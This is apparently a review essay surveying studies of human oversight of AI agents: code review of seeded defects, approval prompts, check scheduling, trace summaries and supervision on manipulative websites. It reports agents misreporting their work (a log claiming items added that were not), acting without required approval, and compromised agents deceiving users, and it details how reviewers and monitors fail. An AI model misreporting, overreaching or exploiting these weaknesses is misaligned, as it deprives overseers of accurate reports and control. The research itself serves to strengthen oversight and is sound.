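In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured what people thought of their own checking, how they checked, and whether their checking worked. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function directly into a file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before they handed in their work, the code had to pass automatic checks, which the instructions warned covered only basic functionality.

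Each round contained one task of each type, in an order that varied between participants. In the no-defect condition, the agent's code was correct and passed the checks. In the silent-defect condition, the code was wrong but still passed. In the blatant-defect condition, the code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

One silent defect was in a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose it.

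Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate ranged from 1 of 12 for the hardest defect to 9 of 12 for the billing defect, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing their results after the first round didn't make their confidence a better predictor of success, although they resolved more defects in the second round (18 of 35, compared with 10 of 36).

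Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to distinguish three dimensions of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, which the researchers measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is their observable actions, such as reading the code, running tests and returning to the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the seeded defect.

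Behavioural oversight was much more common than effective oversight. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks, but only 40 included a check aimed at a risk specific to the task. Of those, 35 produced evidence that could reveal the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 tasks and fixed it in 26, and they resolved two more tasks by other routes. An activity log would show checking in 92% of tasks, although participants succeeded in only 39%. Agent products can record this activity automatically, so companies may be tempted to treat it as evidence of safety.

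More activity wasn't always better, either. Participants typed less when they resolved a defect, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. They spent about 62% of the time not typing, compared with about 43% when they missed the defect. Smart glasses recorded eye movements and a watch recorded heart and breathing data, but neither reliably identified successful checking.

Time on task was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, though some of the extra time may have gone to repairing the defects after finding them. A reviewer at an approval prompt can refuse without repairing the problem, so the 39% resolved may understate what these participants would have caught there. Counting every defect they recognised raises the figure to 32 of 71, or 45%.

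A person's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat informative when compared with each other. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But a person who gave high ratings throughout was not necessarily more thorough than one who gave low ratings.

Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly in this study. When a silent defect came immediately after a blatant one, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful and that a single success relaxes them again. However, the second figure comes from only six people. The tasks also differed between the groups, although the gap in results remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. They call the result suggestive, which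 seems right. Across the whole study, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before meeting a blatant one as afterwards (39% and 40%).

The definition of effective oversight here covers only seeded defects, so rewriting correct code carries no penalty. For an approval prompt, the definition would also need to include the share of legitimate requests that people approve.

### Trust is not the same as delegation

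Many studies ask people how much they trust a system or feel in control of it. In Yan's study, people reported high control with all three permission designs, and the ratings didn't reliably differ. Yet the design in which people wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the one in which they approved each action. Feeling in control may matter to users, but in this case the ratings were a poor guide to how much overreach each design blocked.

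In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) examined how trust relates to how much of a task people delegate. Their 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students, each watched seven short videos and saw an answer to a question about each one. They rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4, then said whether, for a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it and check the result, or delegate the task fully.

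Trust strongly predicted how much participants chose to delegate. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). But in 172 of the 217 trials where participants rated their trust at 3 or 4, they still chose to check the result or reject the help. Even at the highest rating, they chose full delegation in only 27 of 64 trials. A researcher who inferred from high trust that these participants intended to stop checking would usually have been wrong.

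Participants also became more willing to delegate over the seven tasks, while their trust showed no matching trend. They may have been getting used to the system, learning the task or getting tired, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. The results suggest that trust ratings can stay flat while people become less willing to check.

All of this concerns intentions, since participants didn't hand over any real work and a wrong choice had no consequences for them. "Use it and check" could mean glancing at the answer or completely reconstructing it. Chiatti and colleagues therefore propose recording "enacted delegation traces", which describe how much of a task a person hands over, what they check afterwards, and whether they take back control when something goes wrong. They have not yet built or tested a system to record these traces. Such a record would be much better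 evidence of behaviour than a trust rating, but to tell whether the checking worked, researchers would also need to know which of the AI's outputs were wrong.

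## What have studies of approval prompts found?

In studies of approval prompts, people have often approved requests they should have refused. In three studies of ordinary prompts, they approved 40%, 55% and 86% of such requests. In one of those studies, people who saw more of the evidence approved fewer bad requests. It is still uncertain whether arranging the same evidence better helps further. The main study of when to ask for confirmation measured time saved rather than harm prevented.

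### The range of permission designs

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence what an agent may do. They sorted the systems by how users express their wishes, how the software turns those wishes into an internal policy, and how it enforces that policy. Users' control varies widely across the systems. Five take no instructions about permissions and predict the right policy from context, such as the task the user typed. Six let people write rules in ordinary language. Others offer a fixed menu like a phone's permission menu ("Always", "Once", "Never"), and one accepts a policy written as a full computer program.

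Only three of the 21 rely on the user to decide at run time whether an action is acceptable. Two store the answer and apply it to later requests, while the third prompts the user again on every query.

Commercial products depend on prompts much more. Michael and Roesner tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, and four of them used approval prompts at least some of the time. The exception, ChatGPT's agent mode, offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser, and it opened Gmail without asking. Claude's chatbot once created an email draft without a prompt even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. These products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date.

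Michael and Roesner describe how the designs work but don't measure how well people use them. Measuring that requires studies in which people respond to the prompts.

### How often people approve what they should refuse

In Yan's study, people who approved each action individually allowed 96 of 238 overreach actions, or 40%. Without the fairly innocent phone call to the airport, the rate was 32%.

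Yan also tested two designs meant to show users fewer prompts. In one, a language model reviewed each action and referred the doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven overreach actions, but users still approved them in 142 of 308 cases (46%).

In the other design, people wrote a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved 133 of 199 overreach actions, or 67%. This group had the highest approval rate of the three groups for each of the seven actions.

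Participants who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the 199 prompts may have gone to the more permissive participants. But that doesn't explain the whole gap. If we count every overreach action, including those the rules settled automatically, 148 of 245 (60%) went ahead, compared with 40% under individual approval. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment had ended. In the initial randomized sample, the gap was slightly wider, at 25 percentage points.

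Yan didn't ask people why they approved. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already taken precautions. Every action in the private information category was overreach, so choosing "Never" for that category would have blocked all of it without interfering with the task. Only 10 of 35 people chose it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

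Anthropic used this result to justify a product change, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose because they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier refused safe commands in this experiment, so we can't calculate d′ for either. Still, 13.6% is so low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous that only a very large correction would make it respectable.

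The three percentages aren't directly comparable. Some of the overreach in Yan's study was trivial, half the requests that Hossain and colleagues used were malicious, and Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command.

Approval prompts sometimes omit the evidence a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, the agent had permission to act without asking. Some users had granted this to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. These counts don't measure how often prompts fail, because people choose whether to report an incident, but they show that uninformative prompts also cause trouble outside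 the laboratory.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them.

### The ledger study

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval prompt, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, for cases like the invoice example, where the pending action looks harmless and the problem lies in its history. The user's original restriction is quoted at the top of the screen. Below that, the file's history appears beside the exact action that will run. A short statement just above the approve and deny buttons connects the two. In the invoice case, the reviewer reads that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events that support this statement. The ledger never labels the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the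 restriction.

To test the ledger, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities. They assigned 20 to each of four interfaces but did not report whether the assignment was random. After two practice trials, each person made 12 decisions about email, cloud documents or procurement, for a total of 960. Six of the 12 requests were malicious and the rest benign. The workflows behind them had up to 12 steps, and a session took about 20 minutes.

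Each interface built on the one before it. The table gives the results, with d′ and c calculated from the pooled counts:

| Interface | What the reviewer sees | Unsafe approved | Benign approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact action | The above, plus the exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 1.45 | 0.56 |
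| Full log | The above, plus the original restriction and all earlier events in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The ledger cut unsafe approvals by 31 percentage points compared with the plain prompt. But the two interfaces differ in both the facts they show and how they arrange them, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the arrangement. The full log serves as an evidence-matched control, meaning a comparison interface that shows the same facts as the ledger but arranges them differently. The log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 points compared with the plain prompt, which is nearly three quarters of the ledger's improvement. Only the remaining 8.3 points could be due to the ledger's arrangement.

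The 8.3-point difference amounts to ten approvals. Each group had 20 people who saw six malicious requests each. The group with the log approved 39 of its 120 requests, and the group with the ledger approved 29. If three people in the ledger group happened to be careful enough to catch all six, that alone could account for more than half the difference. Decisions by the same person also tend to be similar, so 120 decisions from 20 people provide less information than 120 decisions from 120 people.

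Hossain and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for this and for differences between scenarios. They estimated the difference at −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. Given the model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range. Compared with the log, the ledger might therefore prevent about 20 unsafe approvals in every 100 malicious requests, or it might cause about four more. If the probabilities follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, there is about a 90% chance that the ledger is better than the log.

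That is a good reason to keep studying the ledger, but it doesn't establish an advantage. A one-in-ten chance of no benefit is high for a safeguard, and any benefit could be too small to matter. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. Settling the question would take a much larger sample.

The ledger may also make people less likely to approve benign requests. People using it approved two fewer of these requests than people using the log did, an adjusted difference of −1.7 points (interval −10.9 to 7.5). Hossain and colleagues say they can't claim that the ledger keeps approvals of benign requests within five points of the log's.

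#### What d′ and c add

Like the log, the ledger did better than the plain prompt partly because people had better sensitivity (a higher d′) and partly because they refused more readily (a lower c). They refused 27% of all requests with the plain prompt and 45% with the ledger. At an equal false refusal rate, the ledger's lead over the plain prompt falls from 31 points to about 19, and its lead over the log falls from 8.3 points to about 6.

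The increase in readiness to refuse is also better established than the increase in d′. From the plain prompt to the ledger, c falls by 0.57, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 0.14, while d′ rises by 0.52, with a standard error of about 0.28. From the log to the ledger, d′ rises by only 0.17, with a standard error of 0.27. These rough calculations treat all the decisions as independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

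People probably did understand more with the extra evidence, since their comprehension scores rose from 57% with the plain prompt to 82% with the ledger. But the data don't support the conclusion that better understanding explains all of the drop in unsafe approvals, which fell by more than half. The ledger group's response bias (c = 0.19) is close to neutral, which suits a study where half the requests are malicious. At work, where nearly all requests are legitimate, the same readiness to refuse would block about one in seven legitimate requests.

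Decisions were somewhat faster with the ledger, taking a median of 33.2 seconds compared with 38.6 with the log. The interval for this difference just excludes zero (−11.0 to −0.1 seconds). Workload was about the same. Comprehension was 5 points higher with the ledger, but the interval for that difference includes zero.

#### Where the ledger gave no gain

Hossain and colleagues also broke the results down by type of case:

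| Type of case | Unsafe approved with log | Unsafe approved with ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Local violation | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative violation | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| 12-step workflow | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violation that depends on a link across several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The last row is disappointing because the ledger is meant to connect earlier steps with the pending action. In such a case, an agent might copy private rows into a spreadsheet, make a chart from them, put the chart in a report, and then ask to send the report. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a small diagram of the file's sources might work better.

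The chains may not have given people using the ledger any special difficulty. They approved 23% of the unsafe requests in these cases, about the same as their overall rate of 24%. The gain disappears because people using the log did better here (23%) than they did overall (32.5%). With 30 decisions per interface, either result could easily be chance, and the true difference between the interfaces could be 20 points in either direction. It is too early to redesign the ledger on this evidence.

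The study also left out an important kind of failure, because every consequence statement participants saw was correct. In a real product, an automatic monitor would have to produce these statements and would sometimes get them wrong. People who have learned to rely on the statements may stop checking the underlying events. Hossain and colleagues say that a study with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries is a necessary next step.

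### When to ask

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied how often an agent should stop for a check during a long task. In these checks, unlike the approval prompts described so far, the user inspects steps that the agent has already carried out.

The researchers began by watching eight people use three existing agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. The participants mostly followed the same pattern. They compared the final screen with what they wanted. If the result was wrong, they went through the agent's history from the beginning until they found the first bad step. They then explained the mistake to the agent, which redid the work from that step onwards. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

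Checking more often catches a mistake before the agent builds on it, but each check takes time. Zhou and colleagues wrote this trade-off as a formula. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is:

T(i, j) = C(j) + P(i, j) · V(j) + Σ Q(m) · [D(i+1, m) + K(m) + R(m, j) + V(m−1)]

The user always spends C(j) seconds confirming the result at step j. With probability P(i, j), every step since the last check, at step i, is correct, and the remaining work takes an expected time V(j) if the software schedules all later checks optimally. P(i, j) is the product of the agent's accuracies on steps i+1 to j.

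The sum covers the cases where something has gone wrong. For each step m from i+1 to j, Q(m) is the probability that m is the first bad step. The user then spends D(i+1, m) inspecting steps one at a time until they reach step m, and K(m) explaining the correction. The agent spends R(m, j) redoing steps m to j, and V(m−1) is the expected time to continue from the last good step. A computer can find the best schedule by starting at the end of the task and working backwards.

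In the experiment's eight-step shopping task, for example, the agent gets each step right 87.5% of the time, so it completes all eight correctly in only about a third of runs. Redoing a step takes 20 seconds. If the agent makes a mistake at step 1 and the user checks only at the end, it has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. A check after step 4 would cut that to 80 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 8, the agent redoes one step either way, and the earlier check only takes up the user's time.

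#### The experiment

Forty-eight people from a university community then supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. For each kind of task, every participant completed one run with checks at the times the model recommended and one with a single check at the end. Zhou and colleagues planted an error in each of these runs, based on failures they had seen in real agents. Each participant also did one run with no error, so that they wouldn't expect one every time.

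Scheduled checks cut the average run by 13.5%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. The reduction was 17.4% for shopping, 7.5% for image editing and 15.6% for the game. It also depended on where the error was, much as the formula predicts. Scheduled checks shortened runs by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the scheduled checks.

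These savings come from runs that contained an error. Based on the accuracy figures Zhou and colleagues used, about a third of runs would contain no error, and extra checks can only lengthen those runs. Under the model, an agent's first mistake is also more likely to come early than late, which favours extra checks. The experiment didn't compare the schedule with other sensible rules, such as checking halfway through or before every purchase, although Zhou and colleagues did simulate alternative strategies.

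#### Saving time and preventing harm

Zhou and colleagues say that their model counts only time. It assumes that the agent can redo anything it gets wrong and that a user who checks will always recognise a bad result, but participants in their first study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

A schedule of checks designed to save time can leave out the most important ones. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of payments right, and redoing a payment takes 20 seconds. Checking each payment would save an average of 0.02 seconds of rework, so a schedule based only on time would skip a five-second check. But if each wrong payment causes an unrecoverable loss of $10,000, skipping the check costs an average of $10 per payment. The check would also have to come before the payment to prevent the loss, but the scheduled checks come after the agent has acted.

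In the survey after the experiment, 83% of participants agreed that intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors. This is only their opinion, since nothing in the simulation could do any harm and the researchers didn't measure safety. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the redo term, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. Both suggestions seem sensible but would need their own test, with unsafe approvals as the main outcome.

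### Predicting the action before approving it

*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the security conference DEF CON 34, proposes a prompt meant to make people read a request before they answer it. Reviewers can approve an action only after typing a plain-language prediction of what the agent is about to do. The idea is that people can't easily describe an action they haven't read, although they can press a button by reflex.

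In the poster, Sabri proposes comparing three conditions: an ordinary confirmation, the typed prediction, and a prompt where the agent writes questions for the reviewer. Researchers would plant faults such as a changed parameter, a missing side effect or a misleading summary, then count how often reviewers catch them and how often they flag clean requests. Sabri also asks whether a compromised agent could use its questions to attack the reviewer.

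The abstracts contain no results. A companion abstract describes a pilot in high-school computer science classes, and Sabri's description of a related talk mentions a working prototype "based on 100 students", but neither gives numerical results. For now, the typed prediction is a proposal with a reasonable plan for testing it.

Asking reviewers to predict what the agent will do could plausibly help when the action differs from its description, because they have to look closely enough to describe the action themselves. It seems less suited to the invoice case. A careful reviewer would type "send report.csv to the auditor", and the agent would do exactly that, but the auditor would still receive the raw rows. A trial would therefore need to include some requests where the action matches the prompt's description but is still forbidden. It would also need to run long enough to find out whether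 people keep writing real predictions or start typing whatever lets them proceed.

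## What have studies of live supervision and later review found?

An approval prompt shows the reviewer one action. People who watch an agent work, or read its trace afterwards, can see far more, but they have to find the mistakes themselves. In the studies so far, people who reviewed finished work missed nearly half of the wrong answers, and a clearer display made them more confident without helping them catch more. People who supervised an agent on manipulative websites avoided more traps than they did working alone, but the agent itself probably accounts for some of that improvement.

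### Small errors that people let through

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who already knew something about AI agents. In the first, participants gave the agent three jobs at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, save every tuna appetizer from a recipe site to a file, and work out what a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could use all of Magentic-UI's controls and make more than one attempt.

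The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations, excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical problems.

The mistakes were small and easy to overlook. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. According to the log, the agent had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to a section whose heading was already on the screen. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer.

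The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

Many participants concentrated on the final answer, and some checked further only if something in it seemed unlikely. One noticed that the agent was "not on the official website, which kinda defeats the point", then decided to trust it anyway. Most wanted to do something else while the agent worked, because it was slow. Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, especially when they came back to it after doing other things.

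This study had no comparison interface. The researchers also picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, so 16 wrong results out of 31 isn't an estimate of how often agents fail. What counts as "wrong" is not always clear either. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed each wanted to handle it differently. Another participant saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided five was probably enough.

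### Three ways to shorten a trace

The second study tested whether a summary would make errors easier to find. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, reviewed questions the agent had already answered and judged whether each answer was correct. They could also say they didn't have enough information, which the researchers counted as the right response for some questions.

Each participant used three designs. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The Citation design was a short text explaining the answer, with links to screenshots. The Specification design listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made, such as that museum members wouldn't bring guests. It gave much less detail about what the agent did. The full trace was always available next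 to the summary.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 390 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

The Specification design's clear lead may not be due to the design itself, because each design came with its own questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. Its 65% depends on two questions that participants saw only with that design, and those errors may have been easier to spot. Participants also took over two minutes longer per question with Specification and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for Citation, so some of the gain may have come from the extra reading. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe the study as exploratory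 and used it to choose a design for a proper test.

On average, participants liked the Specification design best and the full trace least. But the full trace came first when the researchers asked which would best help them check an answer.

### Why a sensible process misled people

Six of the 12 participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I could follow a similar process as it did." This is a natural way to judge a colleague's work, because someone who looked in the right places and did things in the right order probably got the right answer.

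It works less well for agents because many of their mistakes happen inside a step. In the recipe task, the sensible process is to open the site, find the appetizers with tuna and save them to a file. An agent that doesn't scroll down follows the same steps. A flowchart of the aquarium task would probably have a box for finding the youth price, whether the agent found the price or made it up. The more a summary leaves out about how the agent carried out each step, the more alike good and bad runs look.

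Some invented numbers show how little a reviewer learns from this. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are wrong, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs with right answers and 85% of those with wrong ones. A reviewer who sees a reasonable process should then raise the probability that the answer is right from 50% to about 53%:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53

The participants who relied on the process seem to have given it much more weight than that. Supporting evidence had a similar effect. One person accepted a wrong answer after finding "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Several either didn't open all the screenshots for a claim or wrongly believed they had checked thoroughly.

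Seeing the agent's process can still help people find errors. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which the question required. An overview is much more likely to reveal a missing step than a step the agent did badly. Participants also got lost when a summary included too little about the process, and some complained that the Specification design felt disconnected from what the agent had done.

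A trace also mostly lists what the agent did, so it reveals little about what the agent never looked at. One participant in the third study said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. The Specification design helps a little, since an assumption such as "no guests" points to an alternative the agent didn't consider.

### A controlled test of a better trace

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the Specification design with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the supporting passage and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. They compared this interface with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace.

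Twelve new participants judged two right and two wrong answers with each interface. The researchers balanced the questions and the order across participants. They hadn't balanced the questions in the second study. Participants had about five minutes per question and could use a web browser freely.

The table gives differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The researchers count 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

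| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

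The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgements, with 37 of 48 correct using the new interface and 35 using the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, but wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. The new interface may have prevented a few false rejections, but it didn't help participants catch more errors in this sample.

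Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that people found errors faster with the new interface. The estimated saving of 41 seconds would be useful and may be real, but the interval around it includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no saving.

The rise in confidence when people were wrong is the most worrying result, but the evidence for it is only slightly stronger. The interval barely excludes zero and is based on just 11 wrong acceptances with each interface. The calculation also treats these as independent, although one person could have contributed several.

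The last two rows of the table compare how confident people were when they accepted wrong and right answers. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one (3.64 compared with 5.05), so a rule such as "look again if you're unsure" might have helped some of them catch the error. With the new interface, confidence was about the same in both cases (4.82 and 4.71), so the rule would not have helped. If this holds up in a larger study, people using the new interface lost a warning sign that they had with the clumsier trace.

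Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks may be the cause, but they didn't test a version without them. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so the reviewer saw a green tick even if the trace falsely recorded a requirement as met. A column of ticks probably looks like the result of an inspection, although it only repeats the agent's claims in a more convincing form. In the ledger study, by contrast, every statement that participants saw was correct.

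Participants also had a lot to check, and they tended to check what was easy. They redid the arithmetic, or made sure that a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error somewhere else. One participant predicted that in everyday life they would check only some of the requirements but would still be glad to have them all. This fits with Kaufman and colleagues' finding that programmers were more confident with a poor explanation than with none.

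The study may have missed a real difference between the interfaces because many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which works equally well whichever trace is on the screen. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble for a low-stakes task. People who rely on the display alone might do better with the new interface, or worse if they trust the ticks.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

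All these participants were looking for honest mistakes. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead studied websites designed to mislead whoever uses them. A dark pattern is a design that manipulates people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked data-sharing box or an optional registration form that looks compulsory. The researchers built 16 mock websites, including shops, social media and video streaming, each with a different dark pattern.

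The researchers first tested six agents without supervision. The agents often avoided a dark pattern without showing any sign that they had recognised it, for instance because they picked the first reasonably priced item and ignored everything else. They also didn't always avoid the patterns they recognised. Two agents noted that a data-sharing box was already ticked but left it ticked. OpenAI's Operator did best, avoiding 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopping to ask the user about the other five.

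The researchers then recruited 22 people through social media and word of mouth. Each did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, without knowing the study was about dark patterns. When supervising, they watched a recording of Operator at work beside a text panel showing its plan. They could pause the video. The researchers counted letting it play on as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

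Tang and colleagues report that participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they were supervising, but their figures show higher avoidance in only 10, with four tied at 100% and two lower. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so one person can move it by 9 points. Average avoidance across all 16 tasks still rose substantially, from 72% to 85%.

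It is less clear how much of this the supervisors achieved. Splitting the tasks by what Operator did in the earlier test gives these averages:

| Dark patterns | People working alone | People supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 that Operator avoided unaided | 90% | 98% |
| The 5 where Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

Nearly half of the total gain comes from the 11 tasks in the top row. If the recordings matched the earlier test, Operator would have avoided the traps in all 11 with nobody watching. The gain on those tasks suggests that Operator was better than people at avoiding those traps, but it is not evidence that supervision works.

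The bottom row is a better test of the supervisors, because the agent had left the decision to them. Supervisors did much better than people working alone when a box was already ticked (80% compared with 33%) or a question was confusingly worded (82% compared with 45%). But they avoided unnecessary registration only 25% of the time, compared with 40% for people working alone, and uncovered hidden information only a third of the time. Tang and colleagues observed that when the agent explicitly asked participants to confirm an action, they almost always examined it and then confirmed it, so the request may have prompted them to check the action without helping them notice the problem.

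Caution also explains part of the gain. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Ending the task avoided the dark pattern even if they hadn't noticed it. Every website in the study contained a dark pattern, so the study couldn't measure how often people would stop an agent on a website without one.

#### What supervision cost

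Participants said they had noticed no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks where they supervised an agent, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people follow what the agent is doing and miss the rest of the page. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the website, realised the bags might be too small, and said they wouldn't have chosen them.

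The interviews make tunnelling plausible, but the 7-point difference could also have arisen because Operator avoided most of the traps, giving its supervisors less reason to notice them.

Noticing a manipulation and resisting it are separate outcomes. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of manipulation in conversations with AI, measured both. Participants could flag any turn in the conversation that seemed manipulative, but 80% of them flagged none. Neither instructions beforehand nor help during the conversation reliably changed this. For a safeguard, the person's decision matters more than whether they can identify the manipulation. But someone who resists one manipulation through luck or general caution may not resist the next.

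Participants also found supervising hard. The display showed the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another, as many products do. Eight participants described switching between the panels and often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had done something. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product, which a supervisor should be able to check at a glance. These accounts come from interviews, not a workload questionnaire, so they don't measure how much harder supervising was than doing the task.

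Many participants were happy to leave typing and searching to the agent but wanted to make decisions about money themselves. One asked to choose from the top three options, which would also have shown them alternatives that the agent's chosen path hid.

### Preventing problems and catching them

In that experiment, nobody could change what the agent did, because the agent had already finished. Several of the same researchers later compared four oversight strategies on the live web, in a study with 48 participants (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*). They define the strategies by delegation structure (how the person and the agent divide the work) and engagement level (how closely the person is involved).

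The researchers measured separately how often the agent took a problematic action and how often people successfully intervened once such an action was visible. The choice of oversight strategy affected the rate of problematic actions more reliably than the rate of successful intervention. With plan-based oversight, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but people didn't become correspondingly better at correcting the ones that remained.

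Multiplying the two rates shows what this means for harm. Suppose that an agent takes a problematic action in 40 of every 100 runs and the user stops half of them, so 20 get through. With a plan, it takes a problematic action in only 20 runs. If the user still stops half, 10 get through. The plan has halved the harm, although the user is no better at supervising than before. (These numbers are invented.)

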